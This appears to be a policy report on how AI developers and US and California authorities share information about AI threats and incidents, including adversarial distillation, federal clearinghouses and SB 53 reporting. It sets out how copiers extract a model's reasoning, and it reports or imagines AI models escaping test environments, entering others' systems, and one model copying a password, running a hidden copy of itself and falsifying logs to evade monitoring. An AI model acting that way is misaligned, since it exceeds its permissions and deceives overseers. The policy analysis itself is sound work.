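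Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when an agency might have to publish sensitive information that a company gave it voluntarily. Export controls matter because sending technical details to a foreign company can count as an export. He also pointed out that many developers already have voluntary channels to the US government, including to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and argued that policymakers should strengthen existing channels rather than build new ones, since established trust would make them faster and more effective. This advice would protect the Forum's position, but the 20 months before the agreement suggest that trust does take time to build.

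*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that these three Forum members hope to launch the authority by early 2027. They based the plan on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The authority's enforcement powers are still unknown, but it could require members to report incidents, which the Forum's voluntary agreement apparently does not do.

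### Sharing intelligence about copied models

The most specific outside account of the channel is Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026). It reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors, a threat to the companies' property as well as to public safety.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model, records the answers and trains a "student" model to reproduce them. The student gains much of the teacher's ability at far lower cost. Developers routinely do this with their own models, for example to make a version small enough to run on a phone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses "adversarial" for cases in which someone copies a model through covert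 or indirect access, often in violation of the developer's terms.

The copier's most valuable target is the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its final answer. Developers usually hide most of this reasoning from users. To get around that, a copier may ask the model to solve hard science problems and write out every step, then save each problem, answer and chain of reasoning as a training example. A copier can also give the model a piece of reasoning to criticize and improve, or ask it to grade answers and explain its grading in full. The explanations show what the model treats as an error and how it weighs different qualities. Some copiers train a separate program to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, then adjust the student until the program can no longer tell them apart.

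Each of these requests also has innocent uses. A student who asks for a worked solution may send the same prompt as someone copying a model, so a single prompt is weak evidence of copying. High volume and repetition across many accounts are more likely to reveal it. If an operator spreads its requests over several companies, each company sees only part of the campaign. Sharing information could help, because a payment detail or prompt template that one company has flagged could lead another to accounts it had missed.

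It is uncertain how far this cooperation has gone. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Two days later, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said that the companies had "announced plans" to share information and to report publicly on Chinese efforts. It thus treated what Bloomberg had learned from unnamed sources as a public commitment. The Forum's February brief describes the methods of copying but doesn't mention exchanging intelligence about them. In June, two months after Bloomberg's report, Meserole told Congress that clearer legal guidance on adversarial distillation would be especially valuable, which suggests that the companies were still unsure how much they could share.

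The published examples of threats do not include distillation, so the agreement covers it only if the companies count copying a model through false accounts as unauthorized access. That reading is reasonable, and the agreement lets recipients improve systems that detect such access, but "for safety and security purposes only". A member that closes a copier's accounts to stop a competitor from offering a cheaper product has a commercial purpose, even though it may use the same evidence and take the same action as it would for security.

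The Forum argues that copying a model poses a security risk because the copier can reproduce its abilities without its safeguards. For instance, training on a model's answers doesn't copy the filters that run alongside it. Meserole warns that foreign rivals could use copying to improve their AI faster, and that hackers linked to their governments could use that AI against the United States. If a developer releases a copied model openly, anyone can use its abilities without a provider to stop them. Meserole notes that attackers have already used DeepSeek's models.

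These points support some concern about copying, but less than they may seem to. Attackers' use of DeepSeek doesn't show that its models got the abilities they needed from distillation. Developers can also add safeguards to a distilled model, or leave them out of one they trained independently. Copying adds risk mainly because a developer that neglects safety may reach a dangerous capability sooner, leaving defenders less time to prepare.

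The commercial motive is much easier to establish. Bloomberg describes the Chinese companies' aim as gaining an edge in the global AI race, and FDD writes of industrial espionage and proprietary information. A cheap copy would take customers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google even if it were safe. Because the companies have this commercial interest, their willingness to cooperate is poor evidence of how large the security risk is, though the risk could still be real.

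Information sharing among developers also can't stop copying on its own. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that favors government action, calls industry defenses necessary but insufficient. It notes, citing Anthropic, that copying at scale still takes substantial computing power, so export controls on chips can limit it.

Cooperation against copying is weak evidence that the agreement works as a safety measure. When OpenAI tells Google about a suspicious group of accounts, it harms a shared competitor and reveals little about its own failings. Sharing a working jailbreak of its own model, or an alarming result from an unreleased one, would give Google information that could hurt OpenAI. The agreement matters most for such findings, but the Forum has published the least about them.

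## The proposed AI information sharing and analysis center and the groups set up since

The Frontier Model Forum's exchange is for AI developers and does not include banks, hospitals or power companies, which increasingly face attackers who use AI. Since January 2025 the US government has announced several wider channels. The best known is the AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC), which the White House proposed in July 2025 and has apparently still not set up. Officials have opened a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds, and a federal task force is designing a reporting system for AI developers.

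### What CISA asks companies to send

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps companies and civilian agencies defend their computer systems. In January 2025 it published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide for companies that want to tell the agency about attacks on AI systems or weaknesses in them. JCDC is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's standing partnership with technology and security companies. Sharing under the playbook is voluntary.

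Companies that build or use AI can report signs of malicious activity and new attack methods to CISA at any time. For a specific incident or vulnerability, the playbook adds a checklist that covers what happened, how and when the company noticed, which AI systems were affected, what technical traces the attacker left and what the company has done about it. For example, if a hospital's AI assistant read an email with hidden instructions and started sending patient files to an unknown address, the hospital could send CISA the email, the address and the name of the model.

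CISA's analysts check the report and compare it with others, much as an ISAC's analysts would. They can then warn the model's developer and other hospitals, bring in other agencies or foreign partners, or publish an advisory. But CISA is a government body, so public-records law applies to what it receives. The playbook refers companies to the 2015 sharing act for protection and lets them label their reports under the Traffic Light Protocol.

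The playbook covers cybersecurity, so its checklist would be little use to a developer whose unreleased model turns out to be good at designing pathogens. It describes how to send information to an agency but does not create a body in which AI companies regularly compare what they have seen.

### The AI-ISAC and its unfinished memo

President Trump's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The center would help spread "AI-security threat information and intelligence across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Critical infrastructure means services such as electricity, water, banking and health care, whose failure would endanger the country. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, would lead the work, working with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director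 and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The plan does not list the members, and its wording could fit two different centers. The phrase "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors" suggests that the center would mainly serve companies such as power companies and banks. Cybersecurity Dive describes a center for the AI industry, where AI companies would exchange threat information and brief the government. Agencies could then warn businesses about new phishing methods, malware that acts on its own, and vulnerabilities in AI models.

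These audiences need different information. A power company can block an address or install a patch, but it can't do much with a report of a jailbreak in a model that somebody else runs, while a rival developer can test the jailbreak on its own models the same day. One center could serve both groups if it kept the developers' material separate, but developers would probably share less if they expected their findings to reach thousands of utilities.

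The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC organized around a technology rather than a sector. Existing centers each serve a sector, such as finance or water, whose members run similar systems and face similar attackers. AI developers do too, but the companies that use their models have little in common apart from using them.

The last detailed official update came on 3 February 2026 from Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quotes him as calling the plan "a pre-decisional memo right now that's working its way through", meaning that agencies were still commenting on a draft and nobody had chosen among its options. One open question was how to divide leadership between government and industry. Andersen knew of no timeline for a launch.

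Andersen said the delay was partly meant to avoid duplication. The administration did not want to build something too similar to what companies already had, and it wanted to get the center right so that the industry would not later feel it needed "a separate, parallel group". Both kinds of duplication have since become more likely, because in July the administration gave a related job to a clearinghouse under the Treasury, and in August an alliance of technology companies proposed its own exchange. By early December 2026, ten months after Andersen spoke, the government had not announced the launch of the AI-ISAC.

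### Whether AI needs a center of its own

The Information Technology ISAC (IT-ISAC), whose members are technology companies, opposed the proposed AI center soon after the plan came out. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is only one of many tools attackers use. They also use phishing and custom malware, and neither has its own ISAC. A bank's security team needs to know which of its threats is most urgent, and a center that tracks only AI-related threats can't provide that information.

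The IT-ISAC also argues that the channels already exist. It has dedicated forums for AI-related threats, and ISACs in different sectors exchange intelligence through a national council. The government can already send these centers intelligence about attackers who use AI, under established procedures for sensitive material. The Action Plan partly supports this argument, because it separately recommends using existing mechanisms to share AI vulnerabilities known to federal agencies.

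The IT-ISAC would lose some of its role, and perhaps some members, to a new center, but its argument is convincing for attacks that use AI as a tool. If criminals use a chatbot to write better phishing emails, the banks that receive them need the same kind of alert as before, and the financial ISAC already knows how to write it.

The argument is weaker when the AI system itself is the problem. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who supported the industry alliance's proposed exchange, argued in August 2026 that existing ways of disclosing vulnerabilities don't fit AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). When an agent finds and uses access that it should not have had, there may be no patch to issue and no vulnerability number to publish. The agent may also behave differently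 the next time, so defenders have no fixed signature to search for.

ISAC alerts usually depend on such signatures. In the earlier example, the second bank could act on the first bank's report because both could search their logs for the same address. To act on a report about an agent's behavior, a company would need to know which model was running, what its instructions were, which tools it could use and what it tried to do. It would then have to recreate the situation with its own agent. Most of the people who can do this are employed by AI developers or companies that build agents.

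This is a good reason for AI developers to have a dedicated forum with suitable expertise, but not necessarily a new organization. The IT-ISAC could host such a forum. It hosted a special interest group for food companies for about ten years before the group became a separate ISAC in 2023. Starting inside an existing center would also save the time needed to write membership rules, though the rest of the process should not take ten years.

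The existing centers are least suited to handling findings about dangerous capabilities. A water utility has no use for evidence that a model can help design a pathogen, and each additional reader increases the information hazard. Neither the IT-ISAC's argument nor the Action Plan's wording about "AI-security threat information" directly addresses such findings.

### Gold Eagle and the software flaws that AI finds

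While the AI-ISAC memo was under discussion, AI models became much better at finding vulnerabilities in ordinary software. In June 2026 President Trump responded with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and its arrangements with AI developers are voluntary. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, one arrangement would let developers submit advanced models for government review before release, and another would have the Treasury establish a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches.

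The clearinghouse opened in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle and brings together AI developers and companies that run essential services. Members will tell each other about vulnerabilities they have found in their software and try not to duplicate each other's work, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Gold Eagle*, describes its three tasks as pooling reports of flaws, ranking the flaws and coordinating the fixes.

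Suppose an AI developer's model scans a free software library and finds an error that would let an attacker take over any machine that runs it. Hospitals and several power companies use the library in their scheduling systems. Without coordination, three other AI developers might find the same error and each write to the volunteer who maintains the library. Through a clearinghouse, they could send one report, and officials could see that the flaw affects hospitals and deserves attention before a hundred less serious ones. The participants would keep the flaw secret until a patch was ready. Then they would have to tell everyone who runs the library, because the patch protects only the machines where it is installed.

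Accounts differ slightly on who runs the clearinghouse. The law firm names the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. Reuters names the Treasury, the National Cyber Director's office, the Defense Department and the NSA, but not CISA. In both accounts, the Treasury has a central role it did not have in the AI-ISAC, and Homeland Security has lost the lead. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that developers of open-source AI models were taking part but did not name them.

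The 2015 sharing act covers security vulnerabilities, which make up most of what Gold Eagle exchanges. But a company could lose the act's protection from lawsuits if it reports a flaw directly to the Treasury or the NSA instead of through Homeland Security's process.

Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI finds in other software. It could also receive reports of flaws in the software around a model, such as the server software that runs it, but a flaw in the model's own behavior is a different kind of problem.

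| | Software flaw found by AI | Flaw in an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Example | An error in a library that hospitals use | The Inception jailbreak |
| Who can fix it | The software's maker, with a patch that each user installs | The model's developer, through new training or filters |
| How to check the fix | Run the same attack on the patched program | Try many variations, since new wording may revive the attack |
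| Who needs a warning | Everyone who runs the software | Developers of models with the same weakness |
| Cover under the 2015 sharing act | Clear in most cases | Depends on what the flaw lets an attacker do |

A company can therefore take part in Gold Eagle without revealing its own models' weaknesses. An AI developer that reports an error in a hospital's software even advertises how capable its model is. This makes it much easier to get useful reports for Gold Eagle than for an exchange of jailbreaks, but heavy use of Gold Eagle would not show that developers are sharing the findings that embarrass them.

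The precedent for this arrangement was Project Glasswing, which Anthropic set up in the spring of 2026 because it judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release. Anthropic chose the participants, who all worked with its model. Gold Eagle involves several developers and puts the government in the middle. Glasswing gave participants access to a model, whereas the clearinghouse mainly shares what models have found.

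Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that cybersecurity experts found some of the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide which flaws to fix first. That would still be useful. If models can produce vulnerability reports faster than people can write, test and install patches, more reports alone will not make a hospital safer, because its staff also need to know which flaws matter most. Egypt Independent's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026), a CNN story, similarly describes operators of critical infrastructure as racing to catch up with models that can find and exploit vulnerabilities.

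### New councils without new immunity

CISA has also rebuilt the framework under which it meets infrastructure companies. From 2006, the government used the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which let officials and companies hold advisory meetings closed to the public. The Department of Homeland Security ended the council in March 2025. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, reports that CISA created the council's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, to expand information sharing and strengthen coordination with companies.

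Andersen had described the plans for the replacement in February. The old council's charter had no explicit focus on cybersecurity, and some operators had no clear place in it. The new framework would let CISA form working groups on topics such as undersea cables or the computers that control industrial machinery. AI developers could fit into such a group more easily than into a council organized by sector.

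But ANCHOR-CI can't give companies immunity from lawsuits, because only a law can do that. Suppose a power company tells a working group how an AI agent got into its control systems. The 2015 sharing act should cover the technical description of the attack. It would probably not cover the company's admission that it had ignored two earlier warnings, since that is not needed to describe the threat. Even if the meeting is private, a customer who sues the power company could still demand its internal records about the warnings. Company lawyers know this and are likely to keep the ignored warnings, the most instructive part of the story, out of the meeting.

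*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report proposing that the United States recognize AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centers. The designation would give the industry access to federal services and tools, and the AI-ISAC would then serve a recognized sector, as other ISACs do. Designation alone would not change what companies can safely share, because liability law would stay the same.

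### The voluntary accord and the federal task force

The administration's voluntary commitments apply more directly to AI developers, but they mostly cover what companies do internally. On 4 August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the text and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. Publishing a test result might help an attacker, but keeping the review rules secret is hard to justify because companies can't follow rules they haven't seen.

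On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the president's preferred term for AI. Trump posted the two-page text on Truth Social. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. xAI and Nvidia do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and two of the Forum's members, Amazon and Microsoft, are not on the list.

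The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
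- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Information about a dangerous model should therefore travel from engineers to the board, but none of the four layers takes it to another company or to the government. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety, and could use these meetings to agree on rules for sharing incidents. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding. It creates no legal duty, although the text allows that some measures might later become law.

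Still, the internal layers could improve sharing. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and it is more likely to notice one if an outside auditor checks its monitoring. By the time the wording on unintended hacking appeared, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

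On 4 October, five days after the signing, Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense.

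The task force took a much stricter tone than the accord. Before its first official meeting on 15 October, its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a reporting system that developers would use to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force adopted its charter at the meeting, starting a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. According to a White House account, those at the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

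The warning about late reporting is difficult to apply because nobody has published a deadline or defined the events that companies must report. For example, it is unclear whether a jailbreak that works on one model in ten attempts would count. Companies that want to stay on good terms with the task force may report everything, which would make the serious cases harder to find, or call their lawyers before they call the government.

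The task force's membership adds to this problem. Ferguson, one of its leaders, also chairs the FTC, which can bring cases against companies for deceptive practices. A developer that tells the task force its model's safeguards failed is therefore reporting to a group led in part by someone whose agency could investigate what the developer had promised customers about those safeguards. The 2015 sharing act limits how regulators may use information about threats to computer systems, but it may not cover the failure of a model's refusal training. A published promise to keep the reports away from enforcement staff would help, and the government would lose little if the FTC could still gather the same facts through its ordinary powers.

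On 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Michael reported progress on national standards for AI developers, which would cover reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, according to EconoTimes. The task force did not adopt a standard. Its three subcommittees work on incident reporting and response, coordination with infrastructure companies, and law enforcement.

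CISA has no visible place in the group. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) pointed out its absence the day after the announcement. A month later, experts predicted that the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without the agency (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). Their concern is reasonable, because CISA wrote the AI playbook and runs the new councils, and its parent department operates the process on which the liability shield depends. If Michael's system bypasses all of this, a power company under an AI-powered attack may have to work out during the attack whether to call CISA, Gold Eagle, the task force or its own ISAC.

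### A fusion center or an industry exchange

None of the groups the government has opened so far was built to circulate evidence that an AI model has a dangerous ability. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had proposed a design for that in 2024, their clearinghouse for dual-use capabilities. They called the process coordinated disclosure and adapted it from the way security researchers disclose software flaws. A software company can usually remove a flaw, but changing one model doesn't eliminate the ability to help with a pathogen once other developers' models have it too. The warning therefore mainly gives people time to prepare, for example by improving the screening of DNA orders before a model with that ability becomes widely available.

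Gold Eagle and this proposal both use the word "clearinghouse," but they would collect different information. Gold Eagle is designed to circulate the software errors that a model finds. The coordinator proposed by O'Brien and colleagues would collect information about the model itself, because finding 500 errors in a week is evidence of a dual-use capability.

Rebecca Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion center, where government and AI companies would combine intelligence about the misuse of frontier models. Fusion centers became common in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as places where agencies combine intelligence that each would otherwise hold alone.

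Hersman's main example is the shutdown of Mythos and Fable in June 2026, which ended when Anthropic restored access on 30 June. The government and Anthropic had no agreed facts or standard process, so they made up the rules during the crisis, in what Hersman calls a "pickup game". The government's conduct looked punitive and arbitrary and left the two sides with little trust in each other.

Hersman expects the next crisis to be harder because it may involve biology. Companies and agencies already have channels for discussing cyberattacks, which are common, but no comparable channel exists for biological attacks, which are rare. A frontier model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one large 2025 test. Hersman acknowledges that the test measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon, but uses it to show how fast models are improving.

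Developers and intelligence agencies also know different things. A developer can see that a model has become better at protein design and that certain accounts keep asking about one toxin. An intelligence agency may know that a hostile group is trying to obtain that toxin, but the information is classified. Neither can judge the danger well alone. A report from the developer to the government would solve only half of this problem, because the developer still wouldn't know which requests to look for. Hersman's argument therefore best supports sharing in both directions, which the task force's planned reporting system does not obviously provide. Other think tanks have made similar suggestions. O'Brien and colleagues' institute now proposes a "federal fusion point for AI risk information", and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues for giving developers national security intelligence.

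Classified information can go only to people with security clearances, which would probably limit a fusion center to a few employees at a few American companies. Those employees might learn that a certain kind of request is suspicious but be unable to tell the engineers who write the filters why. Smaller and foreign developers would hear even less. A center built around intelligence agencies would also have to overcome the distrust that Hersman describes. A company that had just lost its main product for over two weeks might not want to volunteer the next warning.

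On 4 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, an Nvidia-led group of more than 120 technology organizations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). SAFE would let organizations confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses so that others can learn from them. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, said companies now tend to investigate such incidents internally and keep the lessons to themselves. SAFE would focus on learning rather than blame or enforcement.

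Under the draft, a report would lead to a prompt warning to any affected organization and then to a joint review of the model and its safeguards, tools, monitoring, human operators and suppliers. Reports would stay confidential, but much of what people learned from them would become public. Suppose a company's coding agent tries to open a customer database and fails only because an engineer had happened to change the password. The review might find that the agent's permissions were too broad and that nobody had looked at the alert. SAFE could then publish a test that other companies run on their own agents, or a rule that detects the same behavior, without naming the company.

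Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable part of SAFE, since an agent that probes a boundary and fails does not make the news. Mandatory reporting also leaves out near misses more often than other events. But a company gains little from reporting one, because it has suffered no damage, nobody else knows, and the report would show that its controls almost failed. Safety-minded companies may contribute anyway, while the rest could read the published tests without reporting anything. Giving contributors earlier or fuller access could reduce this free-riding, but it would delay help to companies with nothing to report.

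SAFE and a fusion center would differ most in who may take part and what becomes public. SAFE would treat open and proprietary AI systems alike, and its draft rules would prevent any one vendor from controlling the findings. This could bring in companies that the Frontier Model Forum leaves out. However, sharing a working jailbreak or evidence about pathogens in an exchange with more than a hundred members would be risky, because one careless member could leak it. A fusion center could hold that material, but the wider industry would learn very little from it. The two designs would therefore complement each other if someone decided which reports should go to each.

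SAFE also lacks the legal protection that a statute could provide. The alliance has invited outsiders to help write its rules. Its draft principles leave existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations in place, so a member that owes a regulator a report would still have to file it, and a customer could still sue over the incident. A fusion center inside the government could use the rules on classified information to keep a report from the public, but those rules would not protect the reporting company from the participating agencies.

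## Reporting critical safety incidents to California under SB 53

California requires developers to report certain events, whereas the law lets them choose what to send to the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, CISA or the federal task force. Under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, described it as the first state bill aimed at potentially catastrophic AI risks to become law.

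SB 53 keeps the reports confidential but defines critical safety incidents narrowly. It would not have required anyone to report the Inception jailbreak or the jailbreak that led to the shutdown of Claude Fable 5.

### Who must report, and what counts as an incident

The duty applies to every frontier developer. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, have additional duties. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists only two publicly known frontier developers as of January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and counts only OpenAI as large. There are probably more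 frontier developers now, because developers have since trained larger models.

A critical safety incident is any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.)
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
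3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material, and if it involves a frontier model contributing materially to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The act excludes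 risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

These conditions exclude some very large harms. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a person does not count, whatever its scale. If a gang used a model to shut down hospital networks and supervised each step, the developer would not have to report the attack, even if the damage reached $2 billion. Harm that builds up over many separate incidents doesn't count either.

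The act's text also leaves unclear how much harm the second kind of incident requires. If someone makes a nerve agent with a model's expert help and kills 12 people, the developer could argue that a catastrophic risk materializes only when more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured. The state could answer that the risk of a mass-casualty attack materialized when the attack took place, and that the low death toll was luck. The state's reading fits the act's stated purpose of promptly informing public authorities.

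The definition is narrow partly because legislators amended the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists these amendments. One limited certain categories of incident to those that result in harm. Others cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030.

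### Two cases in which nobody is hurt

If a developer discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its most capable unreleased model, SB 53 requires it to report the theft only if the copying results in death or injury. The value of the weights makes no difference, because a catastrophic risk requires the model itself to do something dangerous, and the act does not treat a fall in a company's share price as a loss of property.

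If the thief used the model three months later to plan a poisoning that killed someone, the theft would become a critical safety incident, and the developer would have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. But a developer can't monitor a model on a thief's computers and might never learn that it was used in the poisoning. A report would also be most useful in the first days after the theft, when officials could look for the thief and warn other developers. SB 53 wouldn't require a report then, though other laws might require some notice, for example if the thief also took customers' personal data.

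In a second case, a developer uses a model to maintain its own servers while a separate program monitors what the model does. The model copies an administrator's password, starts a copy of itself on a machine the program doesn't monitor, and edits its activity log to hide this. Two days later an engineer notices a discrepancy and shuts the copy down, and again nobody is hurt.

The developer should report this case. The model deceived its developer, the false log entries defeated the monitoring, and the deception happened during ordinary work. The remaining condition is a materially increased catastrophic risk. The act lists evading the developer's control as one of three ways a model can cause a catastrophe, and a model that secretly runs a copy of itself is doing that. The condition is therefore probably met if the model is capable enough to do serious damage. If the same model had edited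 its log only to hide that it had skipped a routine software test, the developer could reasonably conclude that the deception revealed little about catastrophic risk and not report it.

The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior. If a developer tests a model's hacking skills and the model unexpectedly tampers with the monitoring, the exception does not apply. The developer still decides whether the behavior demonstrated "materially increased" risk. The act does not define that phrase, so a company that would rather not file a report can interpret it in its own favor.

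It is hard to justify requiring a report of the deception but not of the theft. Stolen weights can also increase catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, since the thief can remove the model's safeguards. The Legislature could require developers to report any theft of weights that materially increases catastrophic risk, which is the test it already uses for deception.

A dangerous capability does not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, so a developer does not have to report it if tests find that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it deploys the model, but it may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Other developers may therefore not learn of the finding until the day of release, and may not get the details they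 need to test their own models.

### Deadlines, contents and penalties

A developer usually has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If the developer discovers that the incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. This authority need not be Cal OES.

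The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds, all except deception by a model, require actual harm, so, as LawAI notes, the rule will usually take effect when someone has already been hurt and more harm threatens. If the developer in the first case learned that the thief was preparing a poisoning but had not yet hurt anyone, SB 53 would not require it to call the police, even though it would have strong moral reasons to do so.

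Cal OES must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. For the hidden copy, a single paragraph could cover this. The developer may amend the report if it learns more.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to send logs, explain an incident's cause or describe what they have fixed. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, criticizes state AI laws for requiring incident reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. This gap matters most when a model has falsified its own records, because if the company deletes the remaining server logs in a routine clean-up, nobody can later check the company's account. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted information behind their published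 documents for five years, but it has no similar rule for incident records.

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same limit applies if it makes certain false statements about catastrophic risk or breaks its published safety framework. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the act sets no penalty if they don't.

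### Who may read the reports

SB 53 provides for incident reports, summaries of risk assessments and reports from employees, and it treats each of them as confidential.

| | Incident reports | Internal-use summaries | Employee reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Frontier developers and members of the public | Large frontier developers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
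| Subject | An event that has happened | The company's assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act |
| State recipient | Cal OES | Cal OES | Attorney general |
| Timing | 15 days for developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Any time |
| Onward sharing | Legislature, governor, federal government and appropriate state agencies | No express permission | Same as for incident reports |

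Summaries of the risks from internal use cover a period when outsiders know little about a model. Developers often use new models to write code or run experiments for months before releasing them. A model that could disable the company's monitoring would pose a risk before any customer had access to it. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish assessments of this risk. Legislators dropped that requirement and had companies send confidential summaries to Cal OES instead.

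Cal OES must restrict reports related to internal use to staff with a specific need to know. That wording probably also covers incident reports about internal use, such as one on the hidden copy. The state could learn of a dangerous trend from the summaries before an incident occurs, but their value depends on what each company chooses to assess and how much detail it includes.

All three kinds of report are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The Legislature explained that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold a working attack method or an unrepaired weakness. But the exemption covers the whole report and has no end date, so two years later it would still cover the developer's name and the date of the incident, which there is less reason to withhold.

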